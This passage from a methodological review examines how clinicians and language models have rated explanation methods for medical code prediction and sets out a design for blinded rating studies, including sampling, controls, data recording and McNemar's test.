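| Method | Published 2018 score (of 100) | Reassigned score (of 99) |
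|---|---|---|
| Code description similarity | 48 | 48 |
| Attention (CAML) | 46 | 54 |
| Logistic regression | 41 | 43 |
| Max-pooling (CNN) | 36 | 46 |

Attention now led the word match by six, and the CNN moved ahead of logistic regression. Wood-Doughty and colleagues describe the order as relatively stable, since only two pairs of adjacent methods swapped places. But the swaps affect two of the original study's most interesting results, that a word match did as well as attention and that a linear model beat a neural network.

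The reassignment seems to have given the methods too much credit, since the reassigned scores add up to 191 and the published ones to 171, although the physician's marks were the same. Some accepted snippets must have counted for more than one method. This would happen naturally if several models gave their highest score to the same good snippet, one that names the diagnosis outright. The published 2018 counts are still the better record of the physician's opinion of each method.

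### Predicting the physician's verdict

Even with the right names, the old ratings covered only the old snippets. Wood-Doughty and colleagues therefore trained a classifier to predict whether the physician would have accepted a new snippet. They used word embeddings trained on biomedical text to represent the snippet and the code's description as 200 numbers each, and fed all 400 into a logistic regression. They trained it on the 99 cases with four snippets each.

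They first tested the classifier by holding out one snippet at a time and training on everything else, including the other snippets for the same code. It predicted the physician's verdict correctly 67.2 percent of the time. Its AUC, the probability that it scored a randomly chosen accepted snippet above a randomly chosen rejected one, was 0.726; guessing would give 0.5. When they held out all four snippets of a case together, accuracy fell to 60.6 percent and the AUC to 0.640. The physician had rejected about 55 percent of the snippets, so always predicting "rejected" would have given an accuracy only a few points below 60.6 percent.

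The drop shows that the classifier's accuracy came partly from identifying the code. If the physician accepted three snippets for a code, he probably accepted the fourth too, perhaps because the note was full of evidence. Identifying the code raises accuracy but doesn't help compare methods, since all the methods explain the same codes.

The form of the classifier adds a more basic problem. A logistic regression on two lists placed side by side computes

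> log-odds = a · s + b · d + c

where s stands for the snippet, d for the description, and a, b and c for what the classifier has learned. The snippet and the description enter as separate sums, and no term depends on how well they fit each other. For any one code, b · d is the same for every snippet, so the ranking depends only on a · s. The classifier can learn that some snippets sound more clinical than others and that some codes tend to have good snippets. It can't learn that a snippet about the kidneys supports a kidney code and not a heart code.

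The printed examples show this. For code 442.84 (aneurysm of an abdominal artery), a snippet listing bile duct stents and operations on the bowel and kidney got 0.57, slightly more than the 0.55 for a snippet that describes the aneurysm's treatment. For code 592.0 (kidney stone), a list of conditions including reflux, asthma, osteoporosis and depression got 0.46, just above the cut-off of 0.45 for an acceptable explanation. The snippet about a "large mucus plug", which the physician had marked as highly informative, got 0.38, below the cut-off, even though the same text was among the training examples.

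Wood-Doughty and colleagues used this classifier to rate new snippets from seven methods on the 99 notes. The methods included the DR-CAML variant of CAML, and linear student models of DR-CAML and of HAN, another neural network.

| Method | Snippets above the cut-off (of 99) | 95% interval | Share of simulations won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student of DR-CAML | 52 | 34–54 | 19% |
| DR-CAML | 48 | 34–53 | 22% |
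| Student of HAN | 47 | 33–52 | 10% |
| CAML | 44 | 33–52 | 16% |
| CNN | 42 | 33–52 | 14% |
| Code description similarity | 38 | 32–51 | 13% |
| Logistic regression | 35 | 31–49 | 7% |

The intervals come from a simulation. The first column counts a snippet with a probability of 0.46 as a full success, though the classifier gave it less than an even chance. In the simulation, that snippet succeeds in 46 percent of the runs. Wood-Doughty and colleagues drew 1,000 sets of verdicts this way and counted each method's accepted snippets in every set. The midpoints of the intervals range only from 40 to 44, so most of the spread between 35 and 52 came from the cut-off. DR-CAML also ranked first more often than its student. The authors call the methods "essentially indistinguishable". The intervals are also too narrow, because the simulation treats the classifier's probabilities as correct.

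The classifier's predictions can also be checked against the physician's ratings of the same snippets. With whole cases held out, the predictions put the CNN first with 51, and CAML and logistic regression tied at 47. Under the same reassignment, the physician's ratings gave CAML 54 and the CNN 46. Since the classifier got the order wrong on snippets with known ratings, its predictions can't settle the order of new methods.

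### Two results for the linear student

Wood-Doughty and colleagues conclude that their student's explanations are at least comparable in plausibility to those of DR-CAML. The classifier's scores hardly support this, but some of the printed snippets do. For the mucus plug, the student's snippet is the same as DR-CAML's except that it starts one word earlier. For systolic heart failure, the two snippets are identical and contain the phrase "systolic dysfunction with ef", which the physician had marked as highly informative. In other cases, the student's snippet was clearly better or worse. For internal haemorrhoids, the student found the word "hemorrhoids" in the medical history, while DR-CAML returned a mention of a colonoscopy that had detected nothing. For a depressive disorder, DR-CAML found "depression", while the student returned only a mention of a transfer after a psychiatric evaluation.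 Wood-Doughty and colleagues don't report how often the two methods agreed across all 99 cases.

The coders accepted 9.4 percent of the snippets from Kim and colleagues' student model. This figure is much stronger evidence because people rated the snippets, and it is surprisingly low. In 2018 the physician accepted 41 of 100 snippets from an ordinary logistic regression, which is also a linear model and used the same snippet format. The student model predicted codes far more accurately than that regression, so a linear form and weak predictions can't by themselves explain why nine in ten of its snippets failed.

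Stricter raters probably account for some of the difference, since the lay raters accepted 57 percent of the same snippets. Strictness can't account for all of it, because the same coders accepted 62 percent of the attention snippets. The student may have learned words that merely accompany a diagnosis. A linear model imitating a transformer has to use single words to approximate judgements about whole passages, and the name of a common operation or drug can work well for this without documenting the diagnosis. Something particular to this teacher or to the fitting may also have gone wrong. Readers can't check these explanations from the one printed pair of snippets, which has no label to show which method produced which.

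For now, the coders' ratings should count for more where the two results conflict. But they cover only one linear model distilled from one network, so they don't show that distilled linear models always give poor explanations. The same coders would probably have given higher ratings to the snippets that Wood-Doughty and colleagues print.

### Smaller studies with clinicians

Other researchers have asked clinicians to judge explanations drawn from clinical text, usually as a short addition to a paper about a new model. Most of these studies did not compare explanation methods, so there was no need to hide from raters which method produced each explanation.

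Teng, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes With Knowledge Graphs*, extracted 100 five-word segments that their coding model had weighted heavily. Raters judged 70 of them correct. All 100 came from one randomly chosen record, so the result mostly reflects how the model handled a single patient. The paper calls the raters "doctors" in one sentence and "human coders" in another, and doesn't report their number or any blinding. The raters accepted 10 of the 16 segments with an attention weight of at least 0.8 (63 percent) and 60 of the other 84 (71 percent). Sixteen segments is a small sample, but these results give no sign that a high weight marks a more convincing passage.

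Van Aken and colleagues (2022), in *This Patient Looks Like That Patient*, worked on a related task. Their model, ProtoPatient, predicts diagnoses from the admission note, before doctors have made them. Its highlights therefore tend to show risk factors, such as obesity for type 2 diabetes, instead of stated diagnoses. Two doctors, a specialist and a resident, used the system's demonstration program to examine 20 patient letters with 203 diagnoses. They knew what they were rating and had no other method to compare it with. They found the highlighted words mostly relevant for 150 diagnoses, partially relevant for 25 and hardly relevant for 28.

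The breakdown by type of prediction is more revealing than the total:

| Prediction | Diagnoses | Highlights mostly relevant |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 88 | 78 (89%) |
| Predicted but absent from the record | 71 | 50 (70%) |
| In the record but not predicted | 44 | 22 (50%) |

The doctors found the highlights mostly relevant for seven in ten of the apparently wrong predictions. Some of those predictions may have been right, because many conditions are missing from hospital records. Others may have been wrong despite sensible highlights, because a patient can have all the risk factors for a disease without having the disease, and the highlights will look just as sensible as they would for a patient who has it. A doctor who trusted predictions whenever the highlights seemed relevant would have accepted many of the apparently wrong ones.

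The doctors also judged the model's second kind of explanation, an earlier patient whose note resembles the current one. For 21 of 23 main diagnoses, the earlier patient showed the typical signs, but the doctors found the comparison helpful for only 17. A single "informative" label can't record this difference between a good example of the disease and an explanation that helps the doctor.

Lovelace and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamically Extracting Outcome-Specific Problem Lists from Clinical Notes with Guided Multi-Headed Attention*, compared explanations from two models. Their own model predicts whether a patient in intensive care will die or return to hospital. It extracts a list of medical problems from the notes and computes the risk from that list. Four medical experts read the notes of 25 patients and saw two explanations of the predicted risk of readmission. One was a list of 14 named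 problems, each with its weight and the supporting text. The other was the 14 passages with the highest attention weights in a standard model. The experts rated how well each explanation presented the relevant medical factors on a scale from 1 to 5. The problem list averaged 3.66 and the attention passages 2.85.

Lovelace and colleagues don't report any blinding, and two of the four experts were co-authors. Hiding the names would have achieved little, because a table of diagnoses looks nothing like a column of sentence fragments. They do give separate results for the two outsiders, who rated the list at 3.52 and the passages at 2.92. This difference of 0.6 is statistically significant, but the overall averages imply a difference of about 1.0 for the co-authors. The list also had better wording, more information and a clearer layout, and any of these could have raised its score even if attention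 had found the same evidence.

For one low-risk patient, the attention passages were mostly references to discharge instructions. The paper presents these as clinically meaningless, and they are, but the model may really have used them to predict a low risk, since a patient receiving discharge instructions is presumably well enough to go home. The leaking heart valve in the 2018 examples was a similar case.

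In *XAI for Better Exploitation of Text in Medical Decision Support* (2024), Ravichandran, Grune and colleagues investigated why adding clinical notes to a model that already has laboratory values and other structured data doesn't always improve its predictions. For a model that predicts death in intensive care, they compared the information that explanation methods ranked as relevant with a physician's opinion. The abstract doesn't mention blinding. As in 2018, the comparison relies on one physician's judgement.

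### Language models as raters

A language model can rate thousands of explanations in the time a clinician needs for a few dozen. Unlike the 2022 classifier, it takes the snippet and the code together as input, so its rating can depend on whether the snippet supports the code. Its ratings may still differ from clinicians' ratings, and checking this requires both to rate the same explanations.

Miok, Škrlj and colleagues (2025), in *TT-XAI*, used both kinds of rater on a related task. They took 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones from MIMIC-IV and predicted which patients had stayed in hospital longer than the median. A language model then wrote a few steps of reasoning to explain a long stay, in free text rather than excerpts from the note. It received only the note in one condition, and the note with a list of keywords extracted from it in the other.

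A larger language model, LLaMA-3 70B, scored explanations of 20 cases for clarity and clinical relevance on a scale from 1 to 5. It scored five explanations per case in each condition. Three medical specialists then rated 10 randomly chosen pairs without knowing which condition each text came from.

| Rater | Note only | Note and keywords | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 70B | 3.86 | 4.01 | +0.15 |
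| Specialist 1 | 2.73 | 3.11 | +0.38 |
| Specialist 2 | 1.55 | 3.00 | +1.45 |
| Specialist 3 | 3.45 | 3.33 | −0.12 |
| Average of specialists | 2.58 | 3.15 | +0.57 |

Miok and colleagues report that the specialists' and the language model's evaluations align closely. Both rated explanations written with keywords higher, but with only two conditions, they had a 50% chance of agreeing on this at random. The language model's scores were about a point higher than the specialists' and barely differed between the conditions. The difference in the specialists' scores comes mainly from Specialist 2, without whom it shrinks to 0.13. Specialist 3 slightly preferred the explanations written without keywords.

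The specialists' averages are also inconsistent with a sample of ten pairs. Ten whole-number scores can't average to more than one decimal place, so neither 2.73 nor 3.11 can be the mean of ten scores. All six averages fit eleven ratings of the first condition and nine of the second, so one explanation may have ended up under the wrong label. With only ten pairs, that could noticeably change the result. The language model's scores are also labeled "expert scores" in one of the paper's tables, although LLaMA-3 produced them, according to the paper's description of its method. A reader who sees only the table would take them for a second human evaluation.

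The specialists and LLaMA-3 also rated different texts. To save the specialists time, Miok and colleagues had LLaMA-3 condense each explanation into at most three bullet points, and by their description it worked from both the original reasoning and the keywords. If it did this in both conditions, it also had the keywords when condensing the explanations that were supposed to do without them. The specialists were therefore partly rating LLaMA-3's summaries, while LLaMA-3 had scored the full explanations, which a smaller model of the same family wrote. Because the texts differed, the published scores can't show whether LLaMA-3 and a specialist would agree on any particular explanation.

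## Setting up a blind comparison

Most doubts about the existing ratings come from decisions researchers made before anyone rated a snippet. They let the methods explain different models, kept only the codes two models agreed on, or defined "informative" so broadly that a word match could satisfy it. Such choices can favour one method over another, and later analysis can rarely correct for them.

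### One model and one prediction

A comparison should use a single trained model with fixed weights. The researchers take one of its predictions, such as code 584.9 for a particular note, and apply every attribution method to it. If the methods explain different networks, as in 2018, the ratings reflect the networks as well as the methods. A model with label-wise attention is a practical choice because researchers can then compare attention with integrated gradients, occlusion and LIME on the same prediction. They can also include a linear student model if it was distilled from the same network.

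Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers* that repeated runs of LIME can produce different scores. A researcher who looks at several runs and keeps the best snippet gives LIME an advantage it would not have in the finished tool. For LIME and other methods that vary between runs, researchers can prevent this by fixing the random seed, the number that determines the sequence of random choices, before they look at any output.

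### Which predictions to sample

A random sample of a model's predictions will contain mostly common codes and mostly correct predictions, so the result will describe the easy cases. Rare codes could change the ranking of explanation methods, because a network trained on only five notes with a given code may not have learned which text supports it, while matching words in the note to the code's description needs no training. Wrong predictions matter because reviewers have to catch them, and a method that finds convincing text for them may do harm.

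The simplest remedy is to sort the predictions into four groups, by whether the code is common or rare and whether the prediction is correct or wrong, and draw equal numbers at random from each. The hospital's record omits many conditions, so it can't be used to determine which predictions are wrong. A professional coder who takes no part in the rating should read the notes and decide whether they support the predicted codes.

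A sample with equal numbers of correct and wrong predictions distorts the overall acceptance rate unless the researchers weight the two groups to match the model's actual mix. Suppose 70 percent of a model's predictions are correct, and raters accept a method's snippets for 60 percent of the correct predictions and 20 percent of the wrong ones. The unweighted average is 40 percent, while the weighted average is 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 20, or 48 percent. The two separate rates are more useful than either average, because accepting a snippet for a wrong code is hardly a success.

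A comparison of attribution methods has to count how often each one fails, so bad examples have to stay in the sample. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, about four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital. They checked the examples beforehand to keep out obviously incorrect or irrelevant information, which is reasonable for a survey of which kinds of explanation clinicians like.

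### The same length and format

Longer excerpts contain more evidence, whichever method chose them. In *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed online workers excerpts from film reviews, masked the rest, and asked whether each review was positive or negative. A model had picked the words in some excerpts, and the others contained random words. As the excerpts grew from 10 to 50 percent of the review, the workers' F1 score on negative reviews rose from 0.61 to 0.78 with the model's words and from 0.62 to 0.70 with random ones. A method that returns whole sentences will therefore tend to beat one that returns phrases, even if both find the same place in the note.

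Display can matter even more. In *CHiRPE* (2026), five clinicians rated seven ways of presenting SHAP explanations, including how well each format matched their own understanding of symptom information. On that question, plots of single words averaged 2.0 and a graph with a short narrative averaged 6.0, on a scale from 1 to 7. The sample was small, but a four-point gap could easily hide any difference between attribution methods. In interviews by Haas and colleagues, cardiovascular professionals saw all three explanations for the same patient and predicted risk. They preferred SHAP largely for its graphical display, so we can't tell what they would have thought of its scores in another format.

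To avoid this problem, researchers can reduce every method's output to one score per word and then use the same rule to cut snippets from the notes. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) uses a common output format for the same reason. The fourteen-word window from the 2018 study will work as the rule, but near the start or end of a note it should extend further on the other side to keep its full length. Many networks split unusual words into pieces, so "pseudoaneurysm" may receive several scores. Shen and colleagues gave each word the highest score among its pieces, which also keeps broken words out of the snippet.

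The displayed text should come from the original note, with its numbers and punctuation. Otherwise raters will see fragments such as "ef of seen". If the model's input was stripped of numbers, restoring them shows raters information that the model never used, and this will help some snippets more than others. Training the model on the full text avoids this problem.

### Two controls

Random snippets provide a baseline for interpreting an acceptance rate such as 46 percent. For each case, a program picks a random starting point in the same note and cuts out fourteen words. A summary of 1,485 words has 1,472 possible snippets, and nearly every word appears in 14 of them, so a diagnosis named once will appear in a random snippet about 1 percent of the time, and one named in five separate places about 5 percent. If raters accept 20 percent of the random snippets, they are probably lenient or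 are inferring the diagnosis from indirect signs, and they will treat the other snippets the same way. The program shouldn't avoid passages that another method has chosen, because that would make the baseline too low.

Researchers need to measure this floor because their guesses about it can be badly wrong. Shen and colleagues showed workers 10 percent of a review. The workers judged the review correctly 63 percent of the time when the words were chosen at random and 61 percent when the model had picked them.

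The other control is the phrase that best matches the code's official description. It shows how high a snippet can score without explaining any model. If an attribution method beats the random snippets but not the description match, it has found relevant text, but no better than a simple text search would. When no phrase in a note matches the description, researchers should keep the case and count it as a failure of the control, since leaving such cases out raises the control's score. A stricter control would be a language model that searches the note for the best support for the code without access to the classifier. Unlike a word match, it would also recognise abbreviations.

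A model that has learned nothing can still produce sensible-looking explanations. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes a 2018 experiment on image classifiers in which most of the explanation methods highlighted very similar parts of an image whether the network had learned from correct labels or random ones. A rater who sees only the highlights can't tell which labels the network learned from, so in a study without controls, raters could give such methods high marks.

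### Hiding the methods

Raters who know which method the researchers invented may favour it without meaning to. Clinical trials give some idea of how large this bias can be, because they often rely on someone's judgement of whether a patient improved. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compares unblinded trials, whose assessors knew which treatment each patient received, with blinded ones. It measures a treatment's effect by the odds ratio, which is the odds of a bad outcome with the treatment divided by the odds without it. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratio in unblinded trials was on average 0.64 times the one in blinded trials. At that rate, a treatment with a true odds ratio of 0.80 would appear to have one of about 0.51, a much larger benefit. The estimate is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from 0.43 to 0.96, and an analysis that mixed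 subjective with objective outcomes found practically no bias. The subjective estimate is more relevant here, because marking a snippet as informative or not is a subjective yes-or-no judgement. A later review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, also concluded that unblinded assessors probably overstate benefits.

Authorship labels can change how people rate medical text. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, participants rated advice as slightly less reliable and less empathic when it was labeled as written by an AI, alone or with a human. The label did not affect how easy they found the advice to understand.

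*Real World Human-LLM Interactions* (Ben Shitrit et al., 2026) found no effect of blinding. Five physicians rated language models' answers to clinical questions, and the median rating was 4 out of 5 whether or not they knew the source. However, the physicians questioned the models themselves in the unblinded stage, while researchers obtained the answers in the blinded stage, using new questions. These differences could have masked an effect, and hiding the models' names takes almost no effort, so there is little reason not to do it.

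Researchers should also shuffle the snippets separately for each case, so that their position doesn't give the methods away.

Raters may recognise a method from its explanations even when its name is hidden. Miok and colleagues applied LIME to 20 discharge summaries and collected the ten highest-scoring words from each. The most frequent included underscores, numbers and words such as "no", "and" and "Your". In Hou and Wang's survey, several clinicians disliked attention's highlights on "of" and "with". A rater who notices that one method keeps highlighting punctuation will soon recognise it. Broken words, a typical length and constant repetition of the code's title can also identify a method.

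Uniform windows remove many of these traces. If the rating sheet doesn't highlight the centre, a fourteen-word snippet with an underscore there looks much like any other. But without highlighting, raters can't separate the chosen phrase from its context, and they may accept a snippet because of words the method didn't choose. If the finished tool will highlight phrases, the rating sheet should too, even though this weakens the blinding. Otherwise plain windows are better. Researchers could also remove symbols and function words before picking the phrase. In Miok and colleagues' example this brought up "cystoscopy" and "ureteral", but raters would then be judging the filter along with the method, so every method needs the same filter.

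Studies that compare chatbots with doctors have gone further. In *AI in the Hot Seat* (2026), a cardiologist edited the chatbots' answers to match the physicians' style without changing the clinical content, and the researchers told the 30 evaluators that all the answers came from trainees. Researchers can't edit snippets this way because raters are judging the words themselves. They can still withhold the list of methods until the rating is over, so that raters have less to guess from.

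Removing identifying details may not be enough to blind raters. *Benchmarking publicly accessible large language models for English-language patient-facing acute pancreatitis information* removed model names, logos and timestamps, but could not rule out that raters recognised a model's writing style.

Researchers should therefore test whether the blinding worked. Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues (2025) did so in *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, where three evaluators compared a chatbot's and physicians' answers to 70 questions about medicines. The researchers deleted revealing sentences and randomised the order, then assessed how many of the chatbot's answers the evaluators could identify. In a snippet study, the test can follow the last rating. The researchers describe the methods and show, say, 40 pairs of snippets from cases that the rater has already marked. For each pair, the rater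 guesses which snippet came from attention, rates their confidence in the guess, and notes anything that gave the method away. Pure guessing gives about 20 correct answers on average, and 27 or more only about 2 percent of the time. *AI-Generated Exposure Hierarchies for Body Dysmorphic Disorder* used a similar test with 18 pairs of treatment plans, but the AI's plan always appeared at the top of the screen, so a rater who had worked out one answer could have repeated it for the rest.

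Correct guesses don't prove that a trace revealed the method. If raters expect attention to be the best method, and it is, they will often identify it just by picking the better snippet. Guesses are more informative for pairs in which the rater gave both snippets the same mark.

### Hiding whether the code is correct

Even if raters don't know which method produced a snippet, they may know whether the prediction was right. A rater who knows that the hospital recorded atrial fibrillation may accept a vague snippet about a fast pulse, while one who knows that the code is wrong may reject every snippet, even one that would have misled a busy reviewer. In both cases, the ratings depend less on the snippets and understate the real differences between the methods.

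The sheet should omit the hospital's codes and the model's probability. Raters might assume every code is correct, so the instructions should warn that some are wrong, without giving the number. This blinding can only be partial, since a clinician who sees enough of the note can work out whether a code is correct.

Another safeguard is to ask raters for their opinion before showing them the explanation. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) describes a study of sepsis predictions in which physicians ranked the key features before they saw LIME's explanation, so LIME's ranking couldn't influence theirs. For medical codes, however, raters would have to read the note first, and would then know more than a reviewer who relies on the snippet.

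### Side by side or one at a time

People usually notice small differences more easily when they see two items together. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this with practising lawyers in *JudgmentBench*. A language model wrote documents for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. When the lawyers chose the better of two documents, their choices had an average rank correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, where 1 is perfect agreement. When they scored documents against a list of criteria, the correlation was 0.15, and scoring took more than twice as long. The criteria were much more detailed than a single mark for a snippet, so the gap between the two methods would probably be smaller in a snippet study.

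Another problem with scores is that people use scales differently. In *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of experts' aesthetic judgements, one expert's scores averaged 2.30 and another's 3.65. The share of extreme scores ranged from 10 to 81 percent across experts. The experts agreed more closely when they compared items in pairs.

Asking raters for separate scores rather than pairwise choices can change which method wins. *Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) collected both for the same chatbot answers, and the two formats disagreed in 58 percent of 500 comparisons by people. The disagreement is less serious than that figure suggests, because a tie in one format and a preference in the other counted as a disagreement, and the answers involved tended to be close in quality. But two good attribution methods will often be close in quality too, so the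 format may also matter when comparing them.

Side-by-side rating has its own drawbacks. In *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications*, clinicians found it hard to compare AI and human replies to patients because neither was wrong and the two "had different focal points". Comparative ratings are also hard to reuse, since a rater's mark for a snippet may depend on what else was on the sheet. Wood-Doughty and colleagues raised this problem when they tried to add a new method to the 2018 ratings.

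Ratings made one at a time are easier to extend, but raters carry knowledge from one snippet to the next. A rater who has just read about a patient's aneurysm will find a vaguer snippet from the same note more convincing. Shen and colleagues prevented this by dividing 200 workers into ten groups, so that nobody saw the same review twice. Few researchers can recruit that many clinicians. In *ChatGPT's and Claude's responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, three surgeons rated the answers in two batches at least seven days apart, which helps only to the extent that they forget the first batch.

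For a small study, the best compromise is to show all the snippets for a code together and ask for a separate mark for each, as Mullenbach and colleagues did. The rater then has the same information for every snippet, and the separate marks show in which cases two methods differed. Finally, the rater can choose the best snippet.

### The snippet alone or the full note

A snippet by itself shows what a reviewer would see at first glance, but it can leave out words that change its meaning, such as "her mother had" before "atrial fibrillation". A reviewer with the full note can see the mistake. *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries* gave clinicians the complete record so that they could judge whether a summary was accurate.

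Reading full notes is slow. At 240 words a minute, an average summary takes about six minutes, so 100 of them take about ten hours. Showing raters the full notes can also make their ratings too generous, because someone who has read the diagnosis elsewhere in the note may accept a snippet that only hints at it.

The snippet studies so far haven't compared ratings made with and without the note, so we don't know how much the ratings would change. A study can measure this by having raters mark the snippets twice. Raters first mark the snippets alone, and the sheet locks their answers. They then open the note for a subset of the cases and mark those snippets again. If a method loses many marks at the second step, its snippets look better alone than they are.

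### What to ask

Three questions that sound alike measure different things. Their answers can differ, as in the earlier warfarin example, where the model wrongly proposed atrial fibrillation.

| Question | What it measures | Family history snippet | Warfarin snippet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this explain the code? | Plausibility | Yes | No |
| Is this why the model chose it? | The rater's guess about faithfulness | Probably yes, which is wrong | Probably no, which is wrong |
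| Would this help you check it? | Judged usefulness | Probably yes, though it misleads | Perhaps, because it raises doubt |

The middle question is the least useful, because a clinician can't see inside the model and will tend to answer according to how plausible the explanation seems. The other two are worth asking separately, because answers to such questions can differ. In Hou and Wang's survey, more clinicians said that seeing similar past patients increased their trust than said so of highlighted words, yet they ranked similar patients last for use in practice.

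Even when raters answer separate questions, their overall impression can affect each answer. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), annotators rated some outputs that a model had written for a different request. Such outputs are irrelevant but no less factual, yet the annotators also marked them down for factuality. A clinician who finds a snippet convincing may likewise call it helpful without thinking about the work of checking a code. Satisfaction can also be a poor guide to quality. Ben Shitrit and colleagues found no correlation between physicians' satisfaction with an answer and the accuracy or relevance of the literature it cited.

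The wording should also not favour methods that search for the description's words, as the broad definition used by Kim and colleagues may have done. A stricter question would be "Does this passage, by itself, show that the patient had this condition?" For professional coders, the question could end with "that the record supports this code". The instructions need a few worked examples, including a snippet that shares a word with the title but is not evidence of the condition.

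A short trial run can show whether the scale works. In the study of treatment plans for body dysmorphic disorder, at least 95 percent of the clinicians' ratings on every dimension were 4 or 5 out of 5, which leaves little room to separate good plans from very good ones. For snippets, the answers "no", "yes" and "yes, highly informative" are probably enough, if the instructions make clear that "yes, highly informative" also counts as a "yes".

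### Code 442.84 from start to finish

Mullenbach and colleagues' example for code 442.84, "Aneurysm of other visceral artery", illustrates how one sheet works. Their methods explained different models, which breaks the rule about using one model but doesn't affect the record-keeping. The random snippet is invented.

| Method | Snippet |
|---|---|
| Attention | "and gelfoam embolization of right hepatic artery branch pseudoaneurysm coil embolization of the gastroduodenal" |
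| Logistic regression | The same fourteen words |
| Code description similarity | "coil embolization of the gastroduodenal artery history of present illness the pt is a" |
| Max-pooling | "foley for hemodynamic monitoring and serial hematocrits angio was performed and his gda was" |
| Random | "tolerating a regular diet and ambulating without assistance he will follow up in clinic" |

Embolization is the deliberate blocking of a blood vessel, and a pseudoaneurysm is a pouch of blood that forms beside a damaged artery. "Gda" stands for the gastroduodenal artery, which supplies the stomach and part of the bowel.

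Before anyone sees the sheet, a program merges identical snippets. Attention and logistic regression returned the same text, so the program lists it once and stores both method names in a separate key. If the text appeared twice, the rater could tell that two methods agreed and might think the passage was more important. The rater might also mark the two copies differently by accident, which would create a false difference between the methods.

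The program then shuffles the four remaining snippets and labels them. The rater sees the code, its description and the first two columns of this table, and fills in the third. The marks shown are from the physician in the 2018 study, except the one for the invented snippet.

| Label | Passage | Does it show that the patient had this condition? |
|---|---|---|
| A | "foley for hemodynamic monitoring …" | No |
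| B | "and gelfoam embolization of right hepatic …" | Yes |
| C | "tolerating a regular diet …" | No |
| D | "coil embolization of the gastroduodenal artery …" | No |

Passage D begins at the tenth word of passage B and shares five words with it, but only B contains "pseudoaneurysm". The program should merge only identical snippets, because a single word can change a clinician's rating. For near-duplicates, it can record how many words they share.

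After the rating, the key links each mark to its method. Attention and logistic regression both get full credit for B because each found an acceptable snippet. Crediting only the first method on the list would penalise the other arbitrarily, and splitting the credit would make a method lose points whenever another agreed with it. If the rater also picks B as the best passage, the two methods tie for the win.

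The five methods form ten pairs. Six are discordant, meaning that the rater accepted one method's snippet and rejected the other's. Attention and logistic regression each beat the description match, max-pooling and the random snippet. The other four pairs, including attention against logistic regression, are ties. If attention and logistic regression returned identical text in 40 of 100 cases, only the other 60 could show a difference between them, so a study should report the number of duplicates for every pair of methods.

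### What to record and publish

Totals for each method are not enough for a new analysis. The published file should have one row for every combination of case, method and rater, so a merged snippet appears once for each method that returned it. For attention in the example, the row would hold the following:

| Information | Entry for the example |
|---|---|
| Case | Identifier of the note, code 442.84 |
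| Prediction | Model version, probability, whether the hospital recorded the code, the independent coder's verdict |
| Method | Attention, with its settings and any random seed |
| Snippet | First and last character in the original note |
| Display | Label B, shared with logistic regression |
| Rating | Rater's number and profession, answer to each question, time taken |
| Blinding test | Guessed method, confidence, reason for the guess |

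The character positions identify the passage even when a note repeats the same text. They also help with privacy. Under MIMIC's data use agreement, researchers can't post the notes publicly, but they can publish identifiers and positions, and anyone with access to the database can use these to recover the snippets. Free-text comments may quote the note, so it is safer to share them in a repository with the same access rules.

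The file should come with the instructions, the blank sheet, the program that cuts and merges the snippets, and a list of every case the researchers dropped and why. Other researchers could then exclude the wrong codes, test a different rule for duplicates, or count the discordant pairs for any two methods. They could also show fresh raters a new method's snippets alongside the original snippets, and check whether the originals still receive the same marks.

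## How many cases and raters a comparison needs

In the 2018 study, the physician accepted 46 snippets from attention and 36 from the CNN. Attention's lead could be strong or weak evidence, depending on how often the physician gave both methods the same verdict on a code.

### Ratings in pairs

Both methods explained the same 100 codes, so the ratings come in pairs. Some codes are easy because the note states the diagnosis outright, and almost any method will find it. Others are hopeless because the note contains no evidence. Neither kind helps to separate the methods. Here is one breakdown that would fit the published totals:

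| | CNN snippet accepted | CNN snippet rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention snippet accepted | 28 | 18 | 46 |
| Attention snippet rejected | 8 | 46 | 54 |
| Total | 36 | 64 | 100 |

The 28 codes for which he accepted both snippets count equally toward both totals, so the gap of ten comes entirely from the 26 discordant pairs. Of these, 18 favour attention and 8 favour the CNN.

McNemar's test uses only these pairs. If the two methods were equally good, each discordant pair would be like the toss of a fair coin. Let b be the number that favour attention and c the number that favour the CNN. In b + c tosses, the expected number of heads is (b + c)/2, with a standard deviation of √(b + c)/2. The distance of b from its expected value, measured in standard deviations, is therefore

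> z = (b − (b + c)/2) / (√(b + c)/2) = (b − c) / √(b + c)

If the methods were equal, z would fall below −1.96 or above 1.96 about 5 percent of the time, the usual threshold for statistical significance. In this breakdown, z is 10/√26, or about 1.96, which is right at that threshold.

### Forty-six against thirty-six

For the real study, b − c must be 10, so z is 10 divided by the square root of the number of discordant pairs. That number must be even and could be anything from 10 to 82. The result is significant at the 5 percent level only if there are 26 or fewer discordant pairs. Mullenbach and colleagues don't report the number, and without the method names, no one can calculate it from the ratings file that Wood-Doughty and colleagues received.

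The answer also depends slightly on the version of the test. The formula above approximates the coin-toss probabilities with a bell curve. The exact version adds up the probabilities themselves, and the mid-p version does the same but counts only half the probability of the result that actually occurred. The table gives each version's p-value, the probability of a gap at least this large if the methods were equal:

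| Discordant pairs | Attention–CNN | Uncorrected | Mid-p | Exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15–5 | 0.025 | 0.027 | 0.041 |
| 24 | 17–7 | 0.041 | 0.043 | 0.064 |
| 26 | 18–8 | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.076 |
| 50 | 30–20 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.20 |
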